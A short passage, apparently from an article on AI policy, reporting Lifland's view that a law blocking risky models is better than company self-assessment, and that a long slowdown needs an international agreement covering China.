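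Lifland expects disputes about which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is immature, but still prefers such a law to trusting companies to judge their own work. The law would remove much of Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone, at least with regard to American competitors. It would not bind developers in China, which is why Lifland thinks a long slowdown needs an international agreement.
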